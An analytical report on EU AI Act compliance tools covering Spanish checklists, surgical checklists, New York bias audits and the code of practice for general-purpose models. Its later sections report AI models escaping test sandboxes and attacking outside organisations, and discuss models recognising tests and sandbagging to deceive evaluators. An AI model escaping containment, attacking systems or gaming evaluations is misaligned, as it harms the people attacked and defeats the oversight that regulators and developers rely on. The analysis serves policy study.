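They follow the Act's 2024 text. AESIA promised to revise them after the Omnibus, and in June 2026 the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) still described the revision as pending. The Omnibus became law the following month, so a provider should check the date on its copy before relying on anything the Omnibus changed, such as the rules on sensitive data.

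### From a requirement to a work plan

There is one checklist for each of 12 subjects, from quality management to serious incidents. In its manual, AESIA (2025) describes how each file leads from an article of the Act to a list of tasks:

1. The file splits the article into its paragraphs and summarises each one.
2. It lists the measures AESIA proposes, with questions to help the provider judge whether it already has them.
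3. Each pairing of a measure with a paragraph gets its own row.
4. For each row, the provider rates the difficulty as high, medium or low and chooses one of eight levels of maturity.
5. The spreadsheet converts the maturity level into a task, and the provider adds deadlines and an estimate of the effort.

| What the provider reports | Task in the plan |
|---|---|
| Not implemented, and documentation missing or unfinished (L1, L2) | Document and implement |
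| Documented, but implementation missing or unfinished (L3, L4) | Implement |
| Documented and implemented (L5) | None, adaptation complete |
| Implemented, but documentation missing or unfinished (L6, L7) | Document |
| Not necessary for this system (L8) | None |

This is a sensible way to plan a project, because a company can see that it has, say, forty measures to document and nine to build. But the scale covers only whether a measure exists and whether the provider has documented it. A provider whose training course leaves reviewers as uncritical as before could truthfully choose L5 for that course, and the spreadsheet would mark it as complete. The scale also has no level for a measure that the provider is building and documenting at the same time, which must be fairly common.

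L8 is necessary because not every measure suits every system, but it is also the easiest way to shorten the plan. The provider has to fill in only two columns per row, the difficulty and the maturity level. Neither records a reason, so an authority that later asked why the provider considered a measure unnecessary would have to look elsewhere for the answer.

Providers can also add their own measures. In the sandbox, a department of the digital ministry accepted or rejected each one, with advice from outside experts where needed. AESIA presents an accepted measure as a success for the company, because others in Spain and Europe can then use it. The manual also invites companies outside the sandbox to use the checklists, but for them it mentions only validation by "the corresponding institution".

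### Five rows on human oversight

In its guide on Article 14, AESIA (2025) proposes seven measures and matches them to the article's paragraphs in 18 pairs, so the human oversight checklist should have 18 rows. The guide also lists 32 items of documentation that the measures can produce. The table covers five of the pairs, and its last column is an assessment of what the documents would leave open.

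| Paragraph | Measure | Documents AESIA lists | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1), effective oversight | An interface that both technical and non-technical staff can use | User manuals for the interface | Whether staff notice problems on the screen |
| 14(4)(b), automation bias | A "forced error" mode | Manuals describing the mode | How many errors the staff caught |
| 14(4)(d), overriding a result | A chosen level of human control | A statement of the level, a procedure for it and manuals for the controls | Whether reviewers override the right results |
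| 14(4)(e), stopping the system | A way to switch it off at once | Manuals describing the mechanism or procedure | Whether it stops safely in practice |
| 14(5), biometric matches | A procedure for two separate checks | A governance document that includes the procedure | Whether the second check is independent |

The best idea in the guide is the forced error mode, a function the provider builds to produce some wrong outputs deliberately. The deployer uses it before launch and in training to see who notices them. In AESIA's example, a system for family aid proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income, and the official must spot and correct the error. If an official caught 12 of 20 such errors, the office would have a rough first estimate of how often that person catches them (60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 36 to 81 per cent).

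Yet the required documents include a description of the function but not its results, so an office whose staff caught 2 errors out of 20 could still hand over a complete set of manuals. AESIA also restricts the mode to test environments, since a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one, but people who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. The guide covers only how staff respond to wrong outputs, although the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment mostly erred by rejecting good advice.

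AESIA's guide usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. But its introduction says that human involvement in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. The guide would give a benefits office with 1,000 files a week little help in choosing between these positions.

The passage on biometrics could mislead a provider. AESIA distinguishes "identification", a search through a complete database, from "recognition", a comparison with a limited group chosen in advance, and stresses that the Act refers to identification. A police watch list is such a group, so a provider might conclude that matching faces against one falls outside the two-person rule. However, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a comparison with a criminal database as remote biometric identification. AESIA should correct the passage when it revises the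 guide.

The list also calls for a lot of paperwork. Of the 32 documents, 24 cover eight other subjects, such as logging and cybersecurity. Each of these subjects has three documents: the deployer's requirements, the provider's manuals and a manual for the interface. A provider that followed the whole list would write 21 documents on human oversight, one of them shared with the deployer. It could combine many of them, but a company of five people probably wouldn't know that without being told.

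### The EU's own forms

| Form | Who fills it in | Legal force | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments | Certain deployers of Annex III systems | Compulsory once final | Duty applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Simplified technical documentation | Smaller providers | Optional, but notified bodies must accept it | The Commission has to establish the form |
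| Template for monitoring after sale | Providers | Voluntary | Due by 2 September 2027 |

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the AI Office drafted the questionnaire for this assessment with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Deployers will have to send the results to the market surveillance authority and update them when circumstances change.

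The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1). The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if things go wrong. A public school that buys the exam scorer can answer the questions about timing from its calendar. It has to consider pupils who write in a second language when it answers the question about harm, and it may need error rates that only the provider has. Article 27 doesn't require the school to conclude that the risks are acceptable.

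The European Commission plans to turn the final questionnaire into an automated online tool. The tool will save time, but it will also make it easier for many schools to paste in the same text from the provider's brochure. The AI Office invited deployers to apply by 4 December 2026 to test the draft questionnaire on their own systems. The Office could use the trial to find out whether completing it leads any deployers to change their plans.

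Article 11 lets small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, use a simplified documentation form to supply the contents of Annex IV. A notified body must accept the form for the conformity assessment, but it can still find that the contents fall short. Providers of most Annex III systems assess conformity themselves, so for them the form mainly saves writing. In the recitals of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union also want to extend relief for small firms, where appropriate, to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized enterprise.

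The monitoring template is for the plan that a provider must have for collecting data on its system after sale. While they wait for the template, providers can use AESIA's 38-page guide on the subject, which the law firm Alston & Bird lists among the Spanish documents.

### Checklists in operating theatres

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed, for example, the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the number of sponges.

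Ontario then tested the idea on a much larger scale. From July 2010, its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before each hospital introduced its checklist with the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario, 101 hospitals |
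|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Introduction | Local leader, training and a visit from the researchers | No formal team training required |
| Recorded use | All six selected safety steps taken for 34% of patients before and 57% after | Hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010 |

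If deaths in Ontario had fallen by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the rate would have dropped to about 0.38 per cent. The study was large enough to rule out a fall of that size but not a smaller benefit, because the results are compatible with anything from 20 per cent lower odds of death to 3 per cent higher. If the measured difference was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would easily justify spending a few minutes on a checklist before each operation.

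Differences between the patients explain only part of the gap between the studies. Most procedures in Ontario were day surgery, which is safer. But among patients admitted to hospital, whose death rate was closer to that in the earlier study, the rate fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, again not a significant change. The eight-hospital result was also weaker at the four hospitals in rich countries, where the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

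Staff in Ontario may also have ticked the boxes without doing the work. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports an editorial in which Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted the hospitals' figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist for only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death there fell only among patients with a complete list, but that comparison could overstate the checklist's benefit if staff skip items in the most desperate cases.

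Training may also matter. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the original study, the studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checklists. Most Ontario hospitals ran some form of educational programme, but the province did not standardise them.

The original study may also have overstated the effect. It had no control group, so something else could have improved at the same time, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not explain the result, but the teams still knew about the project. Hospitals are also more likely to publish a success than a failure.

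Later evidence has not settled the matter. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a Scottish study in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6 per cent relative fall in deaths. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar trend, so a general improvement in hospitals is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and other parts of that programme may explain some of the fall. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a debate in the BMJ, Haynes and Atul Gawande argued that the checklist saves lives, while Urbach and Justin Dimick argued that the evidence was too weak to be sure.

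Surgery is also a favourable case for checklists. The list reminds a team of something it can do in the next minute, and there is often good evidence that the step helps. A provider, by contrast, may fill in AESIA's spreadsheet months before anyone uses the system, and nobody has shown that writing an interface manual prevents wrong decisions. The surgical results are more relevant to a short list that a benefits officer uses before stopping a payment than to AESIA's spreadsheet.

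### Bias audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to the AI Act in subject. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports each group's "impact ratio", which is its selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The city sets no minimum, but American employers know 0.8 as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination.

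In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for these documents, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024, and found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies.

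These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether.

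The AI Act deals with this problem somewhat better. Providers that claim the exemption for minor tasks have to register, which gives authorities a list to start from. But a provider that decides its product falls outside Annex III doesn't have to register, so the authority may never hear of it.

The published audits looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a reason not to publish a bad ratio, because it could help a rejected applicant sue, and the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

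An employer can also obtain a good ratio without hiding anything. The city allows employers that use the same vendor's model to pool their data. Suppose one company's tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.67. Other employers add data on 900 men and 900 women, with 540 selected from each group. In the pooled data, the tool selects 60 per cent of men and 58 per cent of women. The ratio rises to 0.97, although it is still 0.67 at the first company.

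Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city agency in charge had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The agency relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The agency had an enforcement workbook for such reviews but did not use it. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and seeing demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

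### The argument against checklists, and the replies

Critics of compliance checklists can build their case from four claims:

1. Completing the items does not guarantee a good result.
2. Once completion counts, people work on the items instead of the result.
3. A fixed list misses new problems.
4. Separate items hide conflicts between them.

If all four are true, a completed checklist is weak evidence that a system is acceptable, and it may reassure people who should keep looking for problems.

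Even the study that made surgical checklists famous supports the claim about results, because the share of patients who received all six selected safety steps was a poor guide to how patients fared. At one of the eight hospitals, that share was already 94 per cent and barely changed after the checklist was introduced, but the complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. At another, no patient received all six steps either before or after, and the complication rate fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent.

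The best reply is that people forget things they know. Across the eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 per cent, and earlier research links that step to fewer infections. At the hospital where nobody received all six steps, that share rose from 30 to 96 per cent. A checklist therefore works best for steps that are known to help and easy to skip under pressure. A provider about to release an update could use a short one to confirm that it has rerun the fixed test set, tried the stop function and corrected the accuracy figure in the instructions. AESIA's 18 rows on oversight are instead for planning.

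Ontario's 98 per cent compliance and New York's flattering ratios are strong evidence that people tend to work on the checklist items themselves. But researchers could spot the suspicious ratios only because every employer had to calculate the same one. If each had described its fairness in its own words, nobody could have counted how many were below 0.8. A common form lets an authority compare systems and use odd patterns to decide where to look first. This works only if the form includes results. A thousand Spanish spreadsheets marked L5 would look alike whether or not the oversight worked, so AESIA should add a column for the latest test result.

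Fixed lists can miss new problems such as prompt injection, which is not among the attacks named in Article 15(5). A large provider can pay people to follow the research, but a company of five may have no method at all without an official list, and many of its mistakes will be ones a list already covers. Haynes and colleagues found that hospitals could introduce their checklist within a month at little cost. AESIA's files are free, but following them can quickly become expensive, as the 21 documents on oversight show. A short core list with a review date would suit small firms better. AESIA's tab for additional measures could help keep such a list current, provided somebody outside the sandbox assesses what companies add.

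Spain's 12 separate files make conflicts easy to miss. One person can complete the file on logging and another the file on data without noticing that detailed logs may contain the personal information the data file is meant to limit. But the files also provide a written record. An inspector can compare the two and ask who decided how to resolve the conflict, which is much harder when the decision exists only in someone's memory. For this to work, the files need to include a name, a date and a reason for each important choice, including every L8. The inspector also has to read them more carefully than New York's agency read its 32 audits.

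## The code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Spain's spreadsheets list the measures, and the provider records its progress on them. The code of practice for general-purpose AI models leaves more to the provider, which writes its own safety framework and sets its own risk limits. The code applies to developers of large models, such as the language model inside a CV sorter. These developers' obligations are separate from the high-risk requirements.

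Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

### Why models have a code

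The Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose AI models. A provider may rely on a code of practice until such a standard is published, and following the standard would then give it a presumption of conformity. But as of October 2026 the European Commission had not requested one. The standards now in development cover only high-risk systems, as the Commission explains in its answers to common questions.

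Lack of time is probably the main reason. The obligations for models began to apply in August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, whereas EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from request to citation. Researchers also disagreed about how to test for the most serious risks, so there was little settled practice to standardise. The audience was small too, as the safety chapter's drafters say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

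The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive versions. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters:

- Transparency: a form for documenting the model, with information for the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model.
- Copyright: commitments on matters such as respecting website owners' instructions to crawlers and handling complaints.
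- Safety and security: ten commitments on systemic risk, which concern only the most advanced models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set these out.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The more than 180 signatories reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different code, on the Act's transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content.

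### What signing gives a provider

Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the chapter's opening pages that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) likewise states that a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but that the code cannot discharge the legal duty and gives no presumption of conformity.

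If the AI Office thinks a signatory did too little testing of its model's cyberattack skills, the signatory can cite the code and present its evidence in a familiar format, but it still has to persuade the Office that its tests were adequate.

Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission (2025) promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from March 2025, the Commission also considers commitments under a code when enforcing the Act, which could mean a smaller fine.

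A developer that does not sign the code has to show that it has other adequate means of complying with the Act. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the Commission considers the code when it assesses those alternatives. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, goes a little further in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describing the choice as signing the code or "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act doesn't require anyone to follow the chapters, but a company that refuses to sign should expect the AI Office to compare its methods with them.

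The 2024 text let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act and so give it "general validity" within the EU. The Commission never did this for the 2025 code, which it and the AI Board only assessed as adequate. The Omnibus then removed the power but kept the adequacy assessment. It was never clear what general validity would have meant for a company like Meta that had declined to sign, and the removal made the question moot.

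### How the safety chapter works

A developer that follows the safety and security chapter goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a "Safety and Security Framework", which describes how it will assess and manage systemic risks, and gives the AI Office a copy.
2. It identifies the risks of each model. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
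3. It sets risk tiers for each of these, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and justifies them.
4. It tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether that risk is acceptable, with a safety margin.
5. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable, and explains the decision in a report to the AI Office.

For cyberattacks, a developer might place a model in the lowest tier if it helps an attacker no more than a search engine would, in the middle tier if it lets a beginner carry out a known attack, and in the top tier if it finds and exploits new flaws unaided. The developer could then decide to release a middle-tier model only with filters and monitoring. The code requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached. But another developer could draw the line between the middle and top tiers elsewhere, and both could comply.

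*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows what such a document might look like for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the chapter, but also on a Californian law and policies that AI companies had already published. A developer can therefore write one framework for several purposes.

### A goal for evaluation, steps for model weights

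The measure on evaluation (3.2) mostly states a goal. Signatories commit to "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, using methods that suit the model and the risk, and to open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. Samwald and colleagues list methods the developer can choose from, including question sets, simulations, attempts to break the safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. An appendix adds criteria for rigour and for outside evaluators, but sets no pass mark.

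The measures on security are more specific. The developer first chooses a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. For the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run), an appendix then lists steps such as these:

- keep a register of every device and location where the weights are stored
- control access to those devices and watch for copying to others
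- encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security
- restrict physical access to the data centres, and inspect them for unauthorised people and devices

An inspector could check most of this list in a few days, but could not check "state-of-the-art evaluation" that way, because they would first have to know what the best laboratories were doing that month.

The difference in style fits the subject fairly well. People have been protecting valuable files for decades, and encryption works the same way whatever the model can do. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon is much newer, and a list of tests from July 2025 would already look dated. The drafters also attached an objective to each security step and let a developer use another method that achieves it. That makes the list easier to keep current than Spain's, but an inspector has to judge whether the substitute is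 as good.

### Commitment 8: four responsibilities

Commitment 8 concerns who inside the company manages systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires the developer to define and assign four responsibilities. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a "healthy risk culture".

Measure 8.1 gives the developer some freedom to fit the roles to its own structure. It also offers a more detailed option, and a developer that takes it is "presumed" to have fulfilled the measure. This presumption does not extend to the Act.

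| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it under the detailed option |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks directly, including the response to incidents | Executives who run activities that create risk, such as the head of research |
| Risk support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
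| Risk assurance | Telling the board whether the whole arrangement works | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Banks have long used a similar arrangement, in which traders answer for their own risks, a separate department monitors them and auditors check both. It is meant to prevent the person who wants to launch a product from being the only judge of its safety.

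The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU Publications Office released on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret the code's measures on allocating responsibility for risk. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It uses the methods lawyers apply to EU legislation, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the measure. It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

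Suppose a developer makes its chief risk officer responsible for monitoring. She has no role in research or product development, so on a literal reading the company has met the condition. But half of her bonus depends on releasing the next model on time. Measure 8.3 mentions incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, so the surrounding text counts against the arrangement. The purpose of the measure also counts against it, because the bonus gives her the same reason to hurry as the people she monitors.

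### Why a list came so soon

The study appeared less than 16 months after the code. The drafters had partly expected something like it, since their statement asked the AI Office to keep adding guidance. They wrote the code for a few companies with large legal and safety teams, and trusted them to work out what "suitable" meant. But once the Office can fine those companies, their lawyers want to know in advance which arrangements it will accept.

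The AI Office has its own reason to want a list, because common items make companies easier to compare, as they did in New York's bias audits. Commitment 8 also suits a list better than most of the chapter does, because whether a company has a risk committee is a question of fact. A checklist for deciding whether a risk is acceptable would be much harder to write.

The study found the most need for clarification in Measure 8.1, which is a little surprising because that measure is more specific than the vague wording on risk culture. Detail seems to create new questions, such as whether an advisory council that a company appoints and pays is independent enough to be a "suitable independent body".

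A company can use a checklist to make sure it has decided who takes over when the risk officer leaves, but the checklist can't show whether the risk officer could stop a release. To find out, the AI Office could ask how often the officer has objected and what happened next. Measure 8.3's signs of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys are useful because they can reveal problems that an organisation chart rarely shows.

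The study is not binding, so a developer can allocate the roles differently and defend its choice. But the Commission enforces the rules on models, so a company that departs from a checklist in a Commission publication would be wise to write down why.

### Practice since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, adds that it can restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

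Two days before that date, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on OpenAI's account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the code. Such accounts are useful, but the company chooses what to put in them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of the most advanced models. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models.

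Two incidents gave the requests some urgency. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

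The Office asked the two companies for more information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Uuk writes that the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

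It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises this doubt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code commits signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself an infringement. If the Act does not apply to models still in testing, the code cannot extend it to them.

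The incidents also show that a measure listed in the code can fail. The code's security measures include sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere, but OpenAI's models got out of the isolated environment they were in.

### Two developers, one model

Outside researchers have found the resulting evidence hard to compare. GovAI reports that developers use different methods, baselines and formats when they test for biological risk. Developers have also concentrated on ordinary public release and paid less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, which give selected customers a version that may carry different risks. Outsiders can see little of how companies respond to worrying results.

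Even a small difference in method can decide which tier a model reaches. Suppose two developers test equally capable models on the same hacking tasks, and both place a model in the top tier if it solves at least half of them. Each model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on any one attempt. The first developer allows one attempt and reports 10 per cent, well below the threshold. The second allows ten independent attempts, and its model solves about 65 per cent of the tasks (1 − 0.9^10). Only the second developer would have to apply its strictest safeguards, even though both used the same threshold. The second method is more realistic, because an attacker can usually try more than once.

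### When a model recognises the test

Another problem with counting an evaluation as done is that some recent models show signs of recognising tests, such as remarks in their written reasoning that a situation looks artificial. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests. In 800 cases the model's reasoning mentions that this may be a test, and the model helps with 8 of those requests. It helps with 20 of the other 200. The developer could truthfully report that the model helped with 2.8 per cent of dangerous requests. But if real requests don't look like tests, 10 per cent is the better estimate, with a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 15 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because the model may have recognised some of the 200 as tests without mentioning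 it.

The 200 requests may differ from the others in some way besides looking more natural, so the developer should also rewrite some of the recognised ones and try them again. The code asks developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately performing badly, but it does not specify a method. A fixed method might not help for long, since descriptions of it could end up in the training data of later models.

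The code generally requires outside evaluators for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about their qualifications and independence. An independent evaluator has less reason than the developer to stop at a flattering result, but a model may recognise the evaluator's tests too. The developer therefore also needs evidence from actual use, which the code covers under monitoring after release. That evidence may be getting harder to collect. The Commission, according to Uuk, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor.

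### Who should set the limits

Many critics object that the companies set their own limits. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office has little control over the definitions it enforces against. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups similarly complain that the most demanding obligations rest on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

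Defenders of the code can reply that regulators know less than developers do. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Developers work with new models for months before anyone outside sees them. If the Office had fixed a limit in July 2025, that limit might now be irrelevant, or so badly designed that a dangerous model would pass.

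That is a good argument for letting developers design the tests, since their engineers may know best how likely a model is to help a beginner attack a hospital. It is a much weaker argument for letting developers decide alone how much risk is acceptable. Their engineers have no special knowledge of how much of that risk the public should bear, and most of the people who would suffer from a cyberattack or a biological weapon are not the developers' customers or shareholders.

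The Office has options between writing every limit itself and accepting whatever the companies propose. Martino Lena suggests a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them, and GovAI makes nine recommendations, partly to make biological risk assessments easier to compare. With only 5 to 15 companies to supervise, the Office could compare their tiers and ask the developer with the most lenient one to justify it. Its own staff could also repeat a few of the most important tests. For both, the Office would need the full test results and enough people to read them, but it would not need to know more than the developers about everything.

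## One recruitment system measured against all the requirements

The code of practice covers models, but a company that builds a product on someone else's model is responsible for the whole product. Suppose an eight-person firm plans to sell a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The tool sends each CV to another company's general-purpose model, turns the reply into a score from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter a ranked list. The firm will launch the tool in January 2028, a month after the requirements for Annex III systems begin to apply.

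Suppose the firm has completed every available list. It follows EN 18286, all 12 of its Spanish spreadsheets show L5, and it has test reports on accuracy, bias, oversight and security. Each list covers one subject, but several of the firm's remaining decisions involve more than one.

### No outsider reads the file first

Like most providers of Annex III systems, the firm assesses the tool itself. In the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, Annex VI sets out three checks:

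1. The firm verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it designed, developed and will monitor the tool matches the documentation.

Checking the documentation against what the firm did is mostly factual. Assessing the tool takes judgement, and in a firm of eight the assessor probably helped build it.

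No notified body checks a recruitment tool, so none can ask for more evidence, run its own tests if the firm's are unsatisfactory, or audit the firm regularly afterwards. Wesley Horion, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, said that letting providers assess whether their own systems are high-risk was a deliberate choice to reduce administrative burdens, but one that "significantly raises the stakes for providers". The same is true of self-assessment under Annex VI, because rejected applicants may be the first to notice the firm's mistakes. The firm could pay an outsider to spend a few days reading the file, although the Act doesn't require it.

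### Requirements that pull against each other

The firm has to decide how much to log. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks, and Article 19 requires the firm to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Detailed logs can also help applicants, who can ask the employer under Article 86 to explain the tool's role in a decision that significantly harms them and the main elements of that decision.

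If the firm stores every CV with its score, it can reconstruct any ranking. But it then holds thousands of rejected people's CVs, and EU data protection law requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. If the firm deletes everything after six months, nobody can reconstruct the ranking for an applicant who complains in month eight. A sensible compromise might be to keep the score, its main reasons, the settings and the model version for longer than the CV. The European Commission plans to issue guidelines on the Act and data protection law jointly with the European Data Protection Board. These guidelines could at least list the fields that a provider normally needs.

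Correcting for bias can make the tool look less accurate. Suppose the firm measures accuracy by comparing the tool's choices with recruiters' decisions on 1,000 past applications, and the recruiters wrongly turned down 30 good applicants because of career breaks. The original tool also rejects all 30, and those rejections count as correct. After the firm corrects the bias, the tool shortlists 20 of the 30, which count as errors. Both versions match the recruiters' decisions on 850 of the other 970 applications, so measured accuracy falls from 88% to 86%.

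| | Measured against the old decisions | Measured after experts correct the 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 88% | 85% |
| Corrected tool | 86% | 87% |

The firm has to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, so testing against the old decisions gives it a commercial reason to undo a good correction. Better test data remove the conflict here, but sometimes a correction really does make the system less accurate. The firm then has to choose which errors to accept, as the bank did in the lending example.

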